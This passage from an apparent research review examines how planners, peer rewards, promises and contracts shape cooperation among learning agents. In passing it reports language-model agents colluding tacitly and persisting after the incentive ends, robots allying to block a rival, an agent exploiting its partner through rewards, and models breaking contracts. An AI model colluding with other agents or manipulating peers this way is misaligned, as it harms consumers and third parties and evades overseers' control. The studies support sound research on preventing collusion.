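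When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost from 1, its value during training, to 1.38 or 1.67, consumer surplus under a single fixed maximum price fell to zero. A rule that adjusted the maximum to current prices did much better if the shop had also trained with some random prices. The sellers couldn't pay each other or exchange messages, so this is evidence against tacit collusion only. If they could make payments, for example, one seller could pay the other to stay hidden.

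A learned regulator can also make welfare lower than it is under collusion. Brero and colleagues report that this happened in an earlier version of Abada and Lambin's study. In the published version, however, Abada and Lambin conclude that a regulator may succeed by intervening while the algorithms are still learning.

Removing the incentive to collude may not stop language models from colluding. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had begun colluding under a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had. When one partner was replaced, the remaining agent kept colluding, and if the reward was still on, collusion formed again with the newcomer. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but partial memory was often enough to sustain it. Cooperation in Stag Hunt similarly outlasted Baumann and colleagues' planner, though in that case the persistence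 was welcome.

A planner can also reward agents for reporting one another. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a test with physical robots controlled by language models, in which a robot arm and a robot car formed an alliance and the car blocked a second arm from reaching its blocks. Under a scheme that included rewards for reporting collusion, the models avoided such alliances, and several looked for collusion to report. Laffont and Martimort's planner makes a side contract unprofitable for the pair, whereas a reporting reward gives each member a reason to betray the other. The reward also gives agents a reason to make false accusations, so the planner needs some way to check the reports.

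## Who may alter rewards, and must agents consent?

A planner that fines colluding agents, or a peer that rewards another agent for cleaning, must be able to change other agents' rewards. In the experiments, the researchers write this ability into the code. When agents belong to different owners, somebody has to hold that authority, and the owners may not agree to it.

### Five powers

Authority over incentives consists of five powers that don't have to go together:

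- changing another agent's reward
- creating money, or collecting it from the agents
- making promises that bind
- imposing incentives on agents that haven't agreed to them
- choosing the objective that the incentives serve

A sponsor who offers a prize can change rewards, fund them and commit to paying, but can't make anyone compete. A tax office can collect money from people who object, but a parliament decides what the tax is for. The table shows which powers the main methods assume.

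| | Rewards it can change | Source of the money | How long its rule is fixed | Can agents refuse? | Who chooses the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues' planner | Everyone's, up or down | New, or moved between agents | Until its next update | No | Researchers |
| MetaGrad in Escape Room | Everyone's, up only | New | Until its next update | No | Researchers |
| AI Economist | Everyone's, by tax and rebate | Collected from agents | One tax year | No | Researchers |
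| LIO | Each other's, up only | New | Until the next update | No | Each agent, for itself |
| DRIVE | Neighbours', up or down | Mostly other agents | Throughout | Partly | Each agent, under the researchers' rule |

Nearly all of these methods impose incentives without the agents' consent. LIO differs from MetaGrad mainly in who chooses the objective. In both, whoever gives the incentives creates the reward and can change the incentives after every update. This freedom allowed the LIO agent in the asymmetric Escape Room to give its partner too little reward once the partner was used to pulling the lever.

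### A planner with unlimited power

Baumann and colleagues point out that a planner with no limit on its payments can add everyone else's reward to each agent's own. All agents then have the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. This removes the dilemma by definition and leaves the planner with nothing to learn.

It also takes a lot of added reward. When all ten players cooperate in the larger prisoner's dilemma, each earns 3 from the game and the planner has to add the other 27, so the planner gives out 270 in total to support environment rewards of 30.

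A planner could avoid this by pooling all the rewards and dividing them equally. In the two-player game, each agent would get 3 if both cooperated, 2 if only one did and 1 if neither did, so cooperating would be the selfish choice. But in their MetaGrad study, Yang and colleagues reject equal shares as a general solution because uniform redistribution of income leads to low productivity.

It works in the prisoner's dilemma because the planner controls the whole of each agent's reward. In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner can share out coins but not labour. Suppose an agent with 10 coins can build a house worth another 10. Keeping all 10 would add about 5.4 to its utility, more than the 2.1 units of labour that building takes. If it had to share them equally with three others, it would keep 2.5 coins, which would add only about 1.4, so it wouldn't build, even though the house would benefit the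 group.

Owners can also delete an incentive they dislike if it is only a number added during training. A fine taken from the owner's bank account is harder to escape, but to impose one, the planner needs legal power over the owner as well as access to the agent. Owners have less reason to resist payments they can spend, so a planner that only pays owners needs less power than one that also fines them.

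Yang and colleagues present their planner as stopping short of direct regulation, because it changes agents' rewards without choosing their policies. Agents must still learn from rewards that depend on the planner's incentives. Baumann and colleagues recommend building agents with transparent intentions and easy ways for others to add rewards and punishments. Nobody has shown that competing owners would want to build such agents.

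### Peers also need access

LIO has no central authority, but it requires every agent to accept reward from all the others and to learn from all of it. The usual cap of 2 applies to each giver separately, so in a ten-agent Escape Room, the other nine could give an agent a total of up to 18 per step, more than the 10 it gets for escaping. A group of peers can therefore have as much influence over an agent as a planner does.

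Yang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how to stop an agent from misusing its incentives to exploit others, and suggest looking for connections to research on reward tampering. Reward tampering usually means an agent gets more reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the task. In LIO, the interference would come from another agent, through a channel the designers provided on purpose.

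An agent that receives a reward of 1.5 for pulling the lever cannot tell from the reward whether it is a fair incentive or an attack. The only difference is whether the rules permit that sender to give that amount for that action. LIO has no such rules, so the dishonest agent in *PIMbot* broke none when it sent a reward of 50 regardless of what the others did.

Learning-aware incentives make consent more important. A worker can compare an employer's offer with the alternatives, but an LIO agent calculates how a reward will change the recipient's policy and chooses the reward for that effect. The recipient could end up with a habit it wouldn't have agreed to. To give meaningful consent, it would have to judge the arrangement before learning from it.

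### Promises that never have to be paid

An outsider can sometimes change behaviour with much less power. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an interested party that can see what the players do and promise them money depending on the outcome, and the players believe the promise. The party can't change the rules of the game, fine anyone or forbid any action. The $k$ in the title is the most it has to pay once the players do what it wants.

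In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing a server halves these amounts. The outsider wants the agents to use different servers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The table lists agent 1's payoff first.

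| | Without promises | With promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Both fast** | 3, 3 | 13, 3 |
| **Agent 1 fast, agent 2 slow** | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 slow, agent 2 fast** | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| **Both slow** | 2, 2 | 2, 12 |

Without the promises, the agents may fail to coordinate. In one equilibrium, each picks the fast server 80% of the time, so they collide in 68% of rounds and earn 7.2 in total. With the promises, agent 1 does better on the fast server whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better on the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They then earn 10 in total, and the outsider pays nothing.

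Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible price of an outcome $z$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \bigl[\,U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\,\bigr],$$

where $U_i(x_i, z_{-i})$ is what player $i$ gets by switching to action $x_i$ while the others stick to $z$. In words, the outsider must pay each player what it would gain by being the only one to deviate. The price is zero exactly when nobody would gain, which means that $z$ is already an equilibrium.

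An outsider who can only pay agents can sustain mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt without paying anything, because neither agent gains by defecting alone. In the original prisoner's dilemma, each agent would gain 1 by defecting alone, so the outsider has to pay 2 in every round. A planner that can fine a lone defector pays nothing once both cooperate. The power to fine agents without their consent therefore saves the planner 2 per round, a third of what the agents earn.

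The promises in the server example are larger than necessary, which makes them easy to exploit. If both agents choose the fast server, they get 16 between them. Agent 1 could pass 2 to agent 2, leaving them with 11 and 5 instead of 6 and 4, at the outsider's expense. Promises of slightly more than 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would be enough to separate the agents. A collision would then give the pair about 7 or 8 in total, which is less than the 10 they get by separating.

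Zero cost also depends on players understanding a promise as soon as they hear it. A policy gradient agent learns only from reward it receives, so the outsider would have to pay for collisions until the agents learned to avoid them. Agents that started by choosing at random would collide half the time at first, so the outsider would pay an average of 5 per round with the original promises and about 1.25 with the smaller ones.

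The outsider also may not know which situation the players are in. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player should choose one action in one situation and a different action in another, but the outsider can't tell the situations apart. To get the right choice in one situation, it would have to pay at least 7 more for the first action than for the second, and to get it in the other, at least 1 less, so no payment works for both.

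Nobody asked the agents in the server example which of them should have the fast server. The outsider could have reversed its promises and given agent 2 the payoff of 6, so a party that can only give money can still decide who does well. Monderer and Tennenholtz say that the interested party may act for the community or for its own benefit.

### Contracts that everyone must accept

An arrangement based on consent needs a way for agents to refuse. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add one to Markov games. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets zero-sum transfers of reward between agents for each combination of state and actions. If any agent rejects the contract, they play the original game. If all accept, the transfers apply automatically until the game ends, though each agent can still choose any action.

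Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in the LIO proof, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A contract that takes 1.5 from a lone defector and gives it to the cooperator leaves each with −1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. Both agents expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so they accept.

Unlike with a "give reward" action, the agents commit to the payments before they act. Without this commitment, an agent in a single round has no selfish reason to pay a partner who has already cooperated, and the partner can foresee this.

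Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out, such as refusing to clean even when a contract makes cleaning worthwhile.

The proof starts from the right to refuse. An agent accepts only if the contract gives it at least what it would get by rejecting. If $W^*$ is the highest possible total and $V_j^{\text{reject}}$ is what agent $j$ would get without a contract, the proposer can keep at most

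$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq i} V_j^{\text{reject}},$$

where $i$ is the proposer. It can reach this limit with a contract that heavily penalises any departure from the best joint plan and uses a payment on signing to collect everything the others gain. The proposer keeps whatever is left after the others get their minimum, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

The others are then indifferent between signing and refusing, but in equilibrium they must still accept. If they refused, the proposer would have to offer slightly more, and no such offer would be optimal because a slightly smaller one would always be better for the proposer.

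In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives the proposer −2 − (−2) = 0, the same as a lone defector would get. Its partner transfers 1 to it for signing and ends up with −2, the same as under mutual defection. In the ten-player version, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, the proposer could, with the consent of all ten players, keep 21 of the total of 30 and leave 1 for each of the others.

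Consent protects an agent only from doing worse than it would by refusing. If refusing leads to a very bad outcome, an agent will accept almost any terms. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make results fairer, though this may reduce the total reward.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that agents can see the full state of the game and that contracts can depend on everyone's actions. If the next state always reveals who departed from the plan, contracts can depend on states alone, which makes them much simpler.

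Contracts must also allow transfers as large as the most an agent could ever earn. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, that maximum is 100. An agent that broke the plan early might have earned far less by then, so a real enforcer would need deposits or credit.

The theorem assumes that only one agent can propose a contract. If two or more can propose, the equilibria may no longer be optimal, because an agent may use its own contract to strengthen its position for when another agent proposes. This fits Jackson and Wilkie's result that two players who can both make offers may reach an inefficient outcome. The sole right to propose is valuable, and the theorem doesn't determine who should get it.

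### Learning to propose and accept

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents, running each combination five times. The experimenters chose the kind of contract for each game, and the agents only had to agree on a number. In Cleanup, the number was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, paid in equal shares by the other agents. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple with few other apples nearby.

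The most lopsided game was Emergency Merge, in which an ambulance is stuck behind slow cars approaching a merge. The ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay, while each car loses only 1. No car has a reason to wait, but the ambulance can offer to transfer reward to cars that let it pass.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached the best possible result in the prisoner's dilemma with contracts, but did less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Agents early in training didn't yet know how to play under a contract, so the proposer got misleading evidence about which contracts were good. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents in two stages, a method they call MOCA. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts for about nine tenths of training. The researchers then froze the agents' behaviour in the game and let them learn which contracts to propose and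 accept.

In Cleanup, Harvest and Emergency Merge, MOCA nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the agents' total reward. It also beat selfish agents and agents that could make gifts. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where selfish agents did best because the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way. In a public-goods game, ordinary learning with contracts did better than MOCA.

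The single controller isn't a true upper limit, because the number of possible joint actions grows so quickly that the controller learns badly with eight agents. The experiments also left out LIO, so they don't show whether contracts do better than the strongest peer incentives.

The training also weakened consent. To help the agents explore, MOCA used the decisions of only two randomly chosen agents to determine whether a contract would pass. With eight agents, this left out five of the seven that could have vetoed it. Christoffersen and colleagues don't test how well the method works when every veto counts throughout training. This matters because a single agent that hasn't yet learned the value of a contract could then block it for everyone.

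### The enforcer behind the contract

Agents in these experiments can't break a contract, because the simulation changes their rewards as soon as they act. Outside a simulation, some party would have to observe the relevant actions, work out the payments and collect them from agents that refuse to pay. In Ng and Shen's marketplace, language models could break contracts, and they failed to honour 21% of those that came due.

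This enforcer is central, but it has less authority than a planner. It needs no objective of its own, and it can't create money or impose payments on an agent that hasn't signed. It is more like a court or a payment system than a government. A corrupt enforcer could still do a lot of damage by misreporting actions or ignoring violations by agents it favors.

Requiring the agents' consent may also leave out people whom a contract harms. The bidders who paid each other to bid zero would have agreed to the contract, and the seller would have had no veto. A consent requirement still needs a rule about whose consent counts.

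### Elected and imposed authority

Experiments with people suggest that the way an authority gets its power can affect how well it works. *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) reports a public-goods game among Ugandan farmers in which a single monitor could punish the other players. Some groups elected their monitor, while others had one chosen by lottery. Central punishment raised contributions, and people responded more to elected monitors than to randomly chosen ones.

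A companion study, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012), combined observational data with experiments on 1,541 farmers from 50 communities. It again found that a central authority from within the community increased cooperation.

Elections may also affect how a central authority compares with peers. *Strike one hundred to educate one* summarizes earlier research, which found that peer punishment promotes cooperation better than punishment by an outside authority, but that an authority elected by the group does better than peers. It made no difference who gave rewards. Planners and LIO agents mostly give rewards, so the evidence on punishment may have little bearing on them even if learning agents behaved like people.

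People can also give power away voluntarily. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), participants could transfer their power to punish to other group members. Peer punishment without transfers failed to stop free-riding, but groups that could transfer the power sustained cooperation. Cooperators who didn't want to punish anyone gave their power to those who did. Such transfers may solve the free-rider problem among punishers, and they create a central authority without anyone imposing it.

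More consent seems to help in other experiments too. The review *Punishment* cites evidence that punishment promotes cooperation more effectively when the group must reach a consensus before punishing.

However, consent may fail in the groups that most need an authority. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into groups by how cooperative they had been in an earlier game. When the experimenters imposed an institution with monitoring and heavy punishments, even uncooperative groups contributed a lot. The institution didn't work when uncooperative groups could vote on how to develop it. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, selfish agents would accept rules that benefit them all, but these participants apparently didn't choose such rules.

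It is unclear how much of this applies to learning agents. A policy gradient agent's update depends on the reward it gets, so a fine has the same effect whether the agents elected the planner or a lottery chose it. Legitimacy is more likely to matter to the people who own the agents and decide whether to connect them to the planner.

### Learning an objective from votes

The people a central planner governs can also choose its objective. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes rather than to maximise a welfare measure the researchers had chosen. Their paper is the original report of the common-fund experiment that Tacchetti and colleagues describe.

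In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Contributions to the fund grew by 60%. The planner had no control over the coins that players kept, so anyone who disliked its rule could contribute nothing.

Training with live players would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played. They then added a model of voting in which a simulated player was more likely to vote for a rule that paid it more relative to its endowment. Reinforcement learning found the rule that won the most simulated votes. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulation.

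The table shows the learned rule's share of real votes.

| Rival way of dividing the fund | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Their payouts depended less on how much each player contributed than the learned rule's payouts did. The learned rule punished free-riders more strictly, returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

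The rule trained on selfish simulated players was also designed to win votes. When endowments were unequal, it sought those votes by paying the three poorer players and neglecting the richer one. Real players in the richer position, who had 10 coins, soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. A planner can therefore fail even when people chose its objective, if its model of how they will respond is wrong.

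In the most unequal groups, the learned rule won 47.4% of votes and had no reliable advantage over dividing the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed. It won 64.5% in groups with equal endowments. In those groups, dividing by fraction is the same as dividing by the number of coins contributed, so each player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin put in.

In their 2025 follow-up, Tacchetti and colleagues explain why the planner could still beat the simple rule. Fully informed, rational players would contribute everything under that rule, but real players have to learn how it works. The planner overcompensated contributors, presumably so that players would learn faster that contributing pays. Unequal endowments make the problem harder because dividing the returns according to coins contributed increases inequality, while dividing them more equally discourages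 the richest player from contributing.

A majority vote gives an individual less protection than the veto in a formal contract. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding safeguards to the planner's objective, similar to legal protections for minorities. The players' main protection in this game was that they could keep their coins, a freedom taxpayers don't have.

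The players didn't know whether a person or a program was dividing the fund, and Koster and colleagues think the players might have preferred a human if they had known. The votes therefore show that the players liked the rule, but not that they would accept an AI system's authority to set it. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to design policies, which elected people could then adopt or turn down.
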